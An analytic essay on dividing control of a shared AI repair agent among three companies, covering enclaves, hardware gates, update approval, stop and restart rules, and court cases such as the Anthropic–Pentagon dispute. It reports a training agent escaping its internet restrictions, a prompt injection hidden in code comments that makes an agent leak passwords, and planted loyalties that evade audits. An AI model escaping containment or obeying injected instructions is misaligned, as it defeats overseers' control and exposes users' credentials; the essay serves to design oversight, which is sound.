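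Trask and colleagues describe a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in which the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used prompts of its own. Each side put its code and secrets into an enclave on Google's cloud, which ran code only after both had approved it. The party that starts the enclave has one special power, the ability to turn it off. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* contrasts this test with a 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK institute, which used only public models and data. OpenMined makes PySyft, so it has an interest in the comparison, but using real secrets on both sides was a significant step.

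The rule that both parties must approve the code is useful to B and C because it is close to what they want for the agent. A system using the rule ran on commercial hardware with a proprietary model.

The pilot was less independent than that makes it sound. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and provided the service that verified the attestation. When mapping who can act alone, those three roles count as one trust domain. AVERI was therefore relying partly on Google to assure it that Google couldn't read its prompts, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this increases the trust placed in the company. Removing the proprietary parts of Gemini's software would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI knowingly accepted that it couldn't inspect all the code. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system to confirm its hash.

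The pilot used a single GPU and a small model. Trask and colleagues think the main obstacle now is the human work of legal agreements and code review, not the cost of computing. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' data, and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

### Hardware that enforces a joint rule

An enclave protects whatever software the parties approved. A stricter approach builds the rule into the hardware, so the chip won't start a job unless the required parties have authorised it.

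*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a small working example. Normally, the software that sends work to an AI chip also writes the chip's settings one at a time, and the chip runs whatever they specify. El-Hadedy put a gate between the software and the chip. A separate board, the authority, seals each complete job with a secret key and a sequence number. The gate holds the job until it has checked all of it, accepts only a number higher than the last, and then writes the settings itself.

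El-Hadedy tested the gate on a board running a language model. The gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or sent again. Each job took about ten microseconds longer to start. In a software simulation, a gate that checked each setting separately let through jobs that combined settings from two approved jobs. For the same reason, B and C should sign each permission as a whole rather than in parts.

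The gate obeys one authority, so the companies would still have to divide control of that board. The design also depends on trusting whoever controls the gate's key, reset and configuration. A reset wipes the key and the memory of past jobs, and somebody could then load a different key. The design does not address physical attacks. If A kept the board in its server room, A would have most of what it needs to get around the gate.

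*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much more ambitious scheme for agreements between states. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the chip's secrets. The second processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on training, and the power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states.

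*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic version in which every approver must sign each rule change and the chip holds their public keys from assembly. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto, because under a k-of-n rule, where any k of the n votes can pass a change, the others could combine to slow down the kind of chip that one state uses. (A state needs n − k + 1 votes to block a change alone.) The drawback of a veto is that the most risk-tolerant approver decides how strict the rules can be.

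A veto over updates that the chips need to keep running also gives each approver a means of blackmail. An approver that had secretly freed its own chips from the rules could refuse to sign, and everyone else's chips would shut down. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group of approvers prolong the existing rules. But then a few approvers could publicly agree to stricter rules and secretly prolong the old ones for some of their own data centres. A possible remedy is to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two conflicting versions, though Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The companies could have the same problem on a smaller scale if A and C signed one permission to show B and a different one for A's servers.

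Such chips are unlikely to be ready soon. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari (2026) reviews 20 mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and finds that enforcement built into hardware is among the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a related mechanism, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. Ansari recommends aiming for chips that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, instead of chips that nobody can tamper with.

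Control of the signing keys would matter as much as the security of the chips. *Resourced Authority* (2026), which considers chips that run only with a signed licence, treats whoever holds the signing key as the governing authority. If A held that key, even the most secure chip would enforce A's decisions.

### The chip maker

Each of these answers adds a party that the contract doesn't mention, the chip maker. It puts the secrets into the chips, vouches for the chips and writes firmware that outsiders can't rebuild. Trask and colleagues say that a cloud company would need the chip maker's cooperation to break an enclave's promises. In the case of A, B and C, the enclave means that A can no longer act alone, but it still can with the chip maker's help. That is a big improvement, since a chip maker has little reason to risk its reputation over a repair agent.

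A system may depend on several chip makers. The Gemini pilot used an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Neither maker was a check on the other, because the weights passed through both chips and a flaw in either could have exposed them. Google Cloud (2026) announced that Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI on users' private data, would expand to Google's servers, with Intel and NVIDIA also involved. A user of that system depends on all four companies.

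Audits often don't cover the chip. NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute, a similar service from Google, but the review excluded the underlying confidential computing platform, which is based on AMD's technology. The review can still be useful for the layers it covered, but B and C should ask what an audit left out before they rely on it.

States have more reason to worry, because a government can pressure a manufacturer in its own territory. Aarne and Petrie suggest passing everything through two security chips, each made by a rival bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ, so that a backdoor in one chip isn't enough. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests publishing the security processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device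 in a thousand would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of a thousand compromised devices. But a single compromised device, which might be enough to steal a model, would almost certainly get through.

A, B and C can't afford any of that, but they can make a targeted attack harder. B could buy the server from ordinary stock, without telling the seller what it is for, and have it delivered straight to the shared data centre. A manufacturer that wanted to help A would then have to tamper with the chips it sells to everybody.

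## Controlling updates and limits on use

Keys and enclaves can hold A to the version of the agent that the companies approved, but everyone will eventually want to replace it as attackers learn new methods and better models come out. Whoever writes the next version decides much of what the agent will do, even without access to the version running now.

Suppose C's researchers trained the agent's models and A only ran them. C couldn't change anything on A's servers. But it could train the next model to refuse repairs to one of B's products, and B would have to accept the refusal along with the improvements or keep the old model. Some made-up numbers show how far C could go. If the old model is worth 60 to B and the new one 80, B will accept any refusal that costs it less than 20. A year later the old model may be worth only 40, and B will put up with twice as much. If a rival then offers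 a model worth 75, the limit falls to 5. In general, B accepts the new version when

V(new) − c > V(alternative)

where c is the cost of the unwanted limits and the alternative is the best thing B could use instead. C's influence therefore grows as the old version ages and shrinks when B has another supplier.

### What an update can change

An update can change the agent without touching the model weights.

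| What changes | Example | What B needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A newly trained model declines to edit payment code | The hash of the weights, and tests, since nobody can read the numbers |
| System instructions | A new paragraph tells the agent to repair A's products first | The old and new text |
| Safety filters | A filter starts blocking repairs that mention passwords | The filter's code and settings |
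| Tool permissions | The agent may now install its own repairs | The signed list of permissions |
| Usage terms | The contract now forbids using the agent on medical software | Notice from A, since nothing on the servers changes |

If B checks only the hash of the weights, it will miss the other four kinds of change.

Unwelcome limits can also appear by accident. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the government one, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to resolve the problem.

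### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The order comes from a much larger dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The department was both customer and operator, as it and its contractors ran Claude on their systems. Anthropic was the outside party, with a contract that limited what they could use Claude for.

Those limits were looser than the ones for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

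On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened that otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were inconsistent, since one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was essential. Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth designated it a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The department gave its units 180 days to remove Claude.

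Emil Michael, an under secretary, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in one operation.

In response to the Pentagon's claims about its control over Claude, Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it can't manipulate the model once it is on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026). The company also denied having any "back door or remote 'kill switch'", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

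In the California case, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a deployed model is static, and Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see the department's prompts. The government offered no evidence to the contrary. The government version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic doesn't receive the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Anthropic therefore had a formal right to forbid two uses but no effective control over either. If the department had broken the terms, the company might never have found out.

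The government then shifted its argument to the update channel. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* quotes a filing in which Anthropic said Hegseth's "true concern" was now that the company would secretly build limits into a future model before delivering it, and that the department's tests might miss them. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned the judges in May of a "very real prospect of new red lines".

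### Two rulings

Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law at issue, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. But she accepted that the department may choose any AI supplier it likes, so the ruling didn't entitle Anthropic to keep both its limits and its contract.

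On 25 September the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. (The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* gets Henderson's view backwards.)

The 2018 law in that case covers the risk that anyone, not only an adversary, might sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulating it, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) notes that he considered such manipulation a "certainty", given the company's restrictions.

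His answer to the kill switch point matters most for anyone sharing control of an AI system. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department would soon need another version, and only Anthropic could make it.

Henderson would have limited "manipulate", like the verbs around it, to subversive or deceptive acts, so the law wouldn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* notes that, under the majority's reading, any developer that can send updates could count as a supply chain risk, and so could a software service that can cut off customers who don't pay.

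The two courts can both be right about the definitions because they interpreted different laws, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the one before her. Their views of the department's motive are harder to reconcile, since Lin found that it had retaliated for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that it had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term.

Neither ruling is necessarily final. Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The petition was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in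 three major cases since 2018. In the California case, an appeal against an earlier, temporary order reached the Ninth Circuit in April, according to a brief by Anthropic (2026).

### Who controlled the next version

Katsas was right that a supplier without a kill switch can still have a lot of power over its customer. But Anthropic couldn't install a new version by itself. According to Lin's order, a new model has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each one before approving it. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise those tests. The smallest group that could switch to a new Claude model was therefore Anthropic, which could withhold improvements, and the department, which could refuse them.

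The value of the department's refusal depends on what its tests can find. Lin observed that the record never explained why the tests would miss hidden biases. The government could have cited *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, in which outside audits mostly missed planted loyalties. But the two sides had been arguing about Claude openly refusing tasks, and the department can test for that by asking Claude to do them.

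The majority judges also worried that the model is unpredictable. Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability gives customers good reason to test any AI model carefully, but it is weak grounds for excluding a particular supplier. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than other models.

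### Predictable performance and limits on use

The department does need predictability, because a military unit that plans an operation around a model has to know beforehand whether the model will perform its task. A refusal halfway through could be worse than never having had the model. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created by a vendor that reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael also said that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the company's limits. If so, the offer was less helpful than it sounds, because a commander can plan around a fixed limit much more easily than around the uncertain outcome of a phone call.

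Anthropic had a reasonable interest too. Dario Amodei told the department that the company had based the limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail. He thought Claude couldn't yet reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that if it were used for surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. A developer often knows more about its model's faults than the customer does, and will share the blame if it sells the model for a job it expects the model to do badly. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which makes it harder to describe the limits as a trap.

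Much of this conflict is about surprise, which a contract could reduce by setting the limits in advance. The remaining disagreement is about whether the department should be able to use Claude for those two purposes at all, and no arrangement for updates can settle that.

### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to its published account, OpenAI accepts use for all lawful purposes but keeps its models in the cloud, retains full discretion over their safeguards, and involves its own security-cleared staff.

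If the account is accurate, OpenAI has more technical control over a running system than Anthropic had. OpenAI could tighten a filter while the department was using the model, whereas Anthropic would have had to train a new model and wait for the department to approve it. The danger described in Michael's memo, that a supplier might interfere during an operation, is therefore at least technically more plausible with OpenAI. The department may trust OpenAI more because it agreed to all lawful uses, but that agreement gives the department only a formal right. If a filter blocked a lawful request, the department would still need OpenAI to change it.

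It is also unclear how much OpenAI's safeguards would prevent. Lin's order quotes an internal memo, published in the press, in which Amodei called the agreed "safety layer" "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor that had just taken his customer, so his opinion should be discounted somewhat. But the problem is real, because a filter can check only what passes through it. If a user asks the model to sort a list of names, the filter may have no way to determine whether the list came from a lawful investigation or from mass surveillance.

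### Terms for the next version

Contract terms can protect A, B and C from surprises. The companies should first define a version as a complete list containing the hashes of its weights, instructions, filters and permissions, along with the current usage terms. A's servers would run only a version whose list the companies have approved, and B and C would each keep a signed copy of the list.

If the companies buy the underlying model from a supplier, they also need the supplier to promise not to withdraw or change that version for a fixed period, perhaps 18 months. New usage limits should apply only after the companies have had enough notice to switch to another supplier. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude, which gives a rough idea of how long a large customer may need.

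Before each switch, the companies should run the old and new versions on the same tasks. B and C would write some of the tests and keep them secret from A. The tests should include repairs the agent should make and requests it should refuse, with pass marks set before anyone sees the results. As with the log receipts, 300 passes without a failure on randomly chosen ordinary work make a failure rate of 1% or more unlikely. But B learns almost nothing from those passes about a hidden rule that takes effect only on a particular date.

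Filters need testing as much as model weights do. When Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's model Fable 5, Anthropic added another layer of protection. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that a government testing unit evaluated both the original and the new safeguards as part of restoring public access to the model.

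Two companies then sign the whole list, as they do with permissions, so that A can't combine last month's filter with this month's instructions. Each signer should also state which tests it ran.

Filters and instructions may have to change several times a week, too often for a full test each time, so the companies could approve a range of changes in advance. A might be free to add a newly discovered attack to a filter's block list, but not to alter the kinds of repair that the agent may make. A would send B and C the exact change the same day. It should have to report stricter filters as well as looser ones, because a stricter filter could stop the agent from repairing B's products. The Pentagon had a similar fear that a company would quietly tighten a filter, though safety overseers usually worry that a company will quietly loosen one.

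The companies should also keep the previous version in working order, with an encrypted copy somewhere A can't delete it. They can then return to it quickly after a bad update. It also gives B a better alternative when A bundles improvements with unwanted limits. The companies need to keep everything on the old version's list, because the old weights with new instructions would be another untested version.

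### An urgent fix that B wants to delay

Suppose the agent is running version 7. At 9 a.m. on Thursday, a security researcher tells A that an attacker can hide an instruction in a code comment and make the agent send out the passwords it uses. A soon has a filter that blocks the attack. A also has new weights ready for the following week and wants to release both together as version 8.

1. At 9:15 A takes away the agent's passwords. The agent can still look for faults but can't install repairs. Any of the companies may do this alone, since any of them may stop the agent altogether.
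2. At 11:00 A sends B and C evidence of the attack and the list for version 8. C sees that the hash of the weights has changed and objects. The contract's emergency procedure covers only parts that people can read, so A resubmits the filter alone as version 7.1.
3. B and C test both versions. The attack works on version 7 in 46 of 50 attempts and on version 7.1 in none. But version 7 completes 380 of 400 past repairs, and version 7.1 only 361. Of the 19 repairs lost, 17 are in B's billing code, where programmers happen to write comments that look like the attack.
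4. At 2 p.m. B asks the others to wait until Monday for a better filter. A and C sign version 7.1 anyway and approve the return of the passwords. B's objection goes into the log.
5. The companies mark version 7 as withdrawn. Otherwise A could use its right to go back to the last approved version and reopen the hole.
6. On Monday A offers version 7.2, with a narrower filter that completes 379 of the 400 repairs and still blocks the attack. All three companies sign it. The new weights go through the full tests as version 8.

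B loses the vote, but it doesn't have to give version 7.1 access to its billing code. If B's servers check every command from the agent, B can block the agent until Monday and repair the code by hand. B shouldn't be able to keep version 7 running for its own use, because that version could still leak passwords that the other companies rely on.

C might also want more tests. If the attack fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%. Another 250 failed attempts overnight would lower that limit to about 1%.

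By taking away the passwords at 9:15, A makes the disagreement much less dangerous. The companies then lose four days of automatic repairs by waiting until Monday. If A had left the passwords in place and attackers had a 5% chance of success each day, the same delay would have carried a 19% risk of theft.

If C had agreed with B, or if nobody at C had answered the phone, A couldn't have installed version 7.1. It is safer for C to name a deputy who can sign when its usual people are away, and for the agent to stay without its passwords until someone signs, than to let A act alone in an emergency. With that power, A would decide what counts as an emergency and could send through any update by calling it urgent.

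The two-company rule also fails if B and C want a fix and A won't write one, because B and C can use their signatures to approve or block a version but not to produce one. They should therefore have an up-to-date copy of the source code and build instructions, and at least one engineer outside A who has already used them to build a working version.

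## Deciding who can stop and restart the system

Formally, any one of the companies may stop the agent, and any two may restart it. This gives B less control than it appears to, because "shutdown" covers four different powers. An engineer at B who can build a new version of the agent still can't switch off the old one, because it runs on A's servers.

### Ordering, carrying out, blocking and restarting

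- Ordering a stop means deciding that the agent must halt, in a way that binds the others.
- Carrying it out means ending the program, cutting the power or taking away something the agent needs.
- Blocking means preventing or delaying a stop that someone has ordered.
- Restarting means setting the agent running again.

Tuesday's vote involved only the first of these powers. A can defeat a two-of-three rule without cheating in the vote or persuading anyone, because A has to carry out the result.

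These powers can be separate even within one company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule from August for serious alarms about its more capable models. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is sensible because it favors stopping when the teams are unsure. On 20 September, an agent in a training run found a way around its internet restrictions. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

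Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* adds that the failure caused confusion about whether the run should have stopped. If a system that is supposed to halt by itself keeps going, people may assume that someone decided to let it. A stop order should therefore name one person to carry it out and another to check, a few minutes later, that the agent has halted.

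B and C can carry out some stops without touching A's machines. C's gateway can refuse the agent's commands, and B can cancel the passwords it gave the agent. Each step stops the agent's work on that party's own systems, which may be all B and C need. To stop the agent everywhere, they could arrange for A's cloud provider to switch off A's servers when it receives a signed order. To make the stop safe, they could give the agent, say, ten minutes to complete or undo its current change. A can have those ten minutes without giving a reason, but asking for longer counts as blocking the stop.

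### How many companies should it take?

Suppose each company has a 2% chance of wrongly ordering a stop in any month and an 80% chance of ordering one when the agent needs stopping. If the companies decide independently, the possible rules perform as follows.

| Who must order the stop | Wrongful stop in a given month | Needed stop missed | Needed stop missed if A carries out only the stops it favours |
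|---|---|---|---|
| Any one company | 5.9% | 0.8% | 20% |
| Any two | 0.12% | 10.4% | 23.2% |
| All three | 0.0008% | 48.8% | 48.8% |

Under the any-one rule, a month passes without a wrongful stop only if all three companies avoid the mistake, so the chance of one is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. The companies miss a needed stop only if all three fail to act, which has a probability of 0.2³, or 0.8%. Under the any-two rule they miss it if nobody acts or only one does:

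0.2³ + 3 × 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.104

Unanimity works only when all three act, with a probability of 0.8³, so it misses nearly half the cases.

The last column shows what happens if A has the only switch and uses it only when A itself wants to stop. B and C's right to order a stop then has no effect, so the any-one rule amounts to A deciding alone. The rate of missed stops rises from 0.8% to 20%, a far larger increase than requiring two approvals instead of one would cause. Even 20% is optimistic, because it assumes that A judges as well as the others. If A earns money from keeping the agent running and never agrees to stop it, the companies miss every needed stop under all three rules.

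Which rule is best depends on what the two mistakes cost. Compared with the any-two rule, the any-one rule adds about 5.8 percentage points of wrongful stops a month and removes 9.6 points of missed ones. Let q be the chance that the agent needs stopping in a given month, D the damage from missing that stop, and W the cost of a wrongful stop. Letting any one company stop the agent is cheaper, roughly, when

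0.096 × q × D > 0.058 × W

If the agent needs stopping about once every four years, q is about 2%, and the any-one rule is worth having if D is at least 30 times W. A wrongful stop might cost the companies $5,000 in delayed repairs, so a missed stop would have to cost at least about $150,000. The theft of C's customer database could easily cost more. The companies should still expect a wrongful stop about every 17 months and shouldn't treat the first one as a scandal.

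But the companies don't judge independently. If B and C both rely on A's reports, and those reports hide the problem in one case out of ten, the any-one rule misses 10.7% of needed stops, compared with 0.8% if all three judged independently. B and C would gain more from one source of information that A doesn't control than from any change in the number of votes.

### Why restarting should need more approvals

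People who design such arrangements commonly recommend requiring fewer approvals to stop a system than to restart it. The companies' allocation already does this, because they can reverse a mistaken stop but perhaps not the damage from a mistaken restart.

If three companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly believing the agent is safe after a stop, and any one of them can restart it, the chance of a bad restart is 27.1%. Requiring two approvals lowers that chance to 2.8%, and requiring all three lowers it to 0.1%.

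OpenAI's decision to resume its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, days before the attack on Hugging Face, looks bad in retrospect. OpenAI says that after the server crash, the security team had blocked a known route to higher privileges and removed exposed passwords and similar credentials. The staff had evidence that they had dealt with the crash, but this did not show that the agents were safe to run. A second approver from outside the team, with less interest in restarting the tests, might have noticed this.

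A wrongful stop costs more the longer it lasts, so a quick way to restart the agent makes it safer to let any one company stop it. If two companies have to agree on a restart and their deputies can be reached, the $5,000 estimate is reasonable. If all three have to agree and one refuses out of resentment, the agent could be off for a month.

If one company can stop the agent and two can restart it, B can stop it, A and C can restart it, and B can stop it again a minute later. In general, if it takes s of n parties to stop a system and r to restart it, two opposed groups can undo each other's decisions forever whenever s + r is no more than n. Requiring all three companies to agree to a restart would end this cycle, but B could then keep the agent off permanently. A better rule lets B stop the agent alone once for any given reason. If A and C restart it after hearing that reason, B needs new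 evidence or a second company's agreement to stop it again.

### Systems that people depend on

The case for easy stopping fails when stopping does serious harm. Three hospitals might share an AI system that checks drug doses and decides which patients a nurse should see first. If the system goes wrong, patients may get the wrong dose. If it is stopped on a ward that no longer has enough staff to manage without it, patients may wait too long for a nurse. If the two harms are equal and the other numbers stay the same, the any-two rule becomes easily the best of the three, because the any-one rule would cause too many wrongful stops and unanimity would miss too many necessary ones.

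The hospitals can do better by changing what a stop does. The system could fall back to an older version, or to a mode in which it only makes suggestions, while staff on call take over the rest. A single hospital could order the fallback, but switching the system off completely might take two. A nurse could also overrule the system for one patient without asking anybody. These changes reduce W only if the fallback works. If a hospital dismisses its spare staff because the system is so reliable, stopping the system becomes dangerous. That hospital should practise running without the system before it needs to.

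For the same reason, stopping may need to take time. An agent in the middle of a database repair can halt in ten minutes, but a ward may need an hour to bring in more nurses. The contract should set that time limit in advance so that the operator can't keep delaying by saying the moment isn't right.

### Expiring authorisation

B and C don't have to make A obey a stop order if the agent needs their permission to keep running. With an expiring authorisation, the agent runs only while it holds a signed permission with an end time, and it halts if the required companies don't sign a new one. A can't renew the permission alone because it can't produce B's signature.

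The more companies that must sign a renewal, the fewer refusals it takes to stop the agent. If two of the three must sign, stopping it takes two refusals, but if all three must sign, one is enough.

If nobody signs permissions in advance, the longest delay before a stop is as long as one permission lasts. For example, if permissions last 24 hours and B and C discover a problem just after signing one, the agent can run for another 24 hours. If A persuades B and C to sign a week's worth of permissions before a holiday, the longest delay becomes a week. The machine that checks permissions should therefore reject any that ends more than 24 hours after the machine receives it.

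Permissions that expire sooner allow the system to be stopped faster, but they also cause more accidental stops. Suppose each company's signing server has a 1% chance of being unreachable at any renewal, and a failed renewal can't be retried.

| Life of a permission | Longest delay before a stop | Accidental stops a year if two of three must sign | Accidental stops a year if all three must sign |
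|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | One hour | 2.6 | 260 |
| One day | One day | 0.11 | 11 |
| One week | One week | 0.015 | 1.5 |

A daily permission signed by two companies would fail by accident about once in nine years. The companies can make such failures even rarer by renewing the permission every 12 hours, which gives them half a day to fix a failed renewal before the agent halts. The longest delay before a halt is still 24 hours. Renewing early would not protect against an outage that lasts all weekend or one that affects all the signing servers at once.

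When a renewal fails by accident, the agent should halt in the same safe way as for an ordinary stop, give up its passwords and leave the log running. It should not have an emergency mode that lets it continue when it can't reach B and C, even if A wants one, because A could trigger that mode by disconnecting the network cable. If the agent's work is too important to interrupt, the companies should name a substitute signer outside A.

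A day is too long to wait when the agent is leaking passwords, so the companies still need the immediate stop that any one of them can order. The expiring permission covers the case where A ignores that order. If B orders a stop, A disobeys and C agrees with B, then B and C refuse to sign and the agent halts within the day. If C sides with A and keeps signing, the agent continues, which the contract allows because two companies may restart it.

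This scheme fails if A controls the clock, because A could set its servers' clock back an hour every hour and a 24-hour permission would never end. A could also remove the check on the permission. C's gateway solves both problems for C's systems, since it has its own clock and can refuse commands from an agent whose permission has lapsed. On A's machines, the check belongs in the approved software inside the enclave. But an enclave may take the time from the machine around it, which A controls. To avoid this, the enclave could get signed times from servers that B and C run, and halt if they stop arriving. It could also count the agent's actions, so that a permission ends after 500 repairs or 24 hours, whichever comes first. The count is a reliable limit only if A can't reset it by restarting the machine. These measures would not constrain a second, unprotected copy of the agent.

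### The stop power as a bargaining chip

A company that can stop the agent can also threaten to stop it to get better terms. Suppose the agent saves A and C $10,000 a day each but saves B only $2,000. B could threaten to stop the agent unless its fee is lowered, and cite safety concerns as the reason. If A and C can restart the agent without B, they risk losing only a few hours of work. If they need B's consent, each day of stoppage costs them $20,000 together and costs B only $2,000, so they will probably agree to the lower fee. B could use renewal in the same way, and a refusal to renew can look like a technical fault.

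The contract would work better if it charged nothing for stopping the agent by mistake and required the company that stopped it to give a written reason within an hour. If a referee later finds that the reason was false, the company pays for the lost work. If companies had to pay for every stop, an honest engineer with a worrying alert would hesitate to stop the agent.

Suppliers often have a stronger version of this power, because a customer can't restart a service that someone else runs. Anthropic denied having a kill switch over the Pentagon's copy of Claude, which ran on servers the company didn't control. The customers in the following cases used their suppliers' servers.

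In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. Cursor makes a popular tool for programmers, and SpaceX develops the competing Grok models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposed 12 November as the end date, about 11 weeks away. A supplier may understandably not want a rival as a customer, but the decision depended on who owned Cursor, which its programmers and users couldn't control. The notice at least gave them time to move to other models. If the repair agent depended on a single supplier, A and C could lose it too if B were sold.

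In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by an Israeli military intelligence unit, but continued other work for the Israeli military. The Guardian and two partner outlets had reported in August that the unit stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft said that its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and that a review of its own business records, not the customer's data, had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The military had denied in August that Microsoft stored or processed data for it, and after the cut-off an Israeli official said it would not damage operations. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the recordings elsewhere within days of the first story. If so, Microsoft could end only its own part in the surveillance. The power to stop one supplier's service is a weak safeguard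 when the customer has a few weeks to move to another supplier.

Court staff and Microsoft have given different accounts of how Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, lost his email account. The United States imposed sanctions on Khan in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled the account and that Khan had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both accounts could be literally true, because Khan could lose his account while the court kept its service. But they leave open whether Microsoft disconnected him, asked the court to do it, or merely knew about it. A shared record of who ordered the disconnection and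 who carried it out would settle this. The case also involves a government outside the contract that could make it illegal for the supplier to serve a particular person. A, B and C should add such governments to their map of who can stop the agent.

### What outsiders could confirm about OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI chose to pause training twice in 2026. It said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". If that account is right, the pauses were real sacrifices, and being able to stop itself makes a company much safer. But outsiders had to rely mainly on OpenAI to learn what had stopped and when it restarted.

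Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August pause covered only some aspects of training. OpenAI described a two-week halt to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI announced all this on 18 August and described the two weeks in the past tense, so outsiders could not have watched the pause as it happened. An operator that writes the conditions for stopping can also change them between stops, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework at the time.

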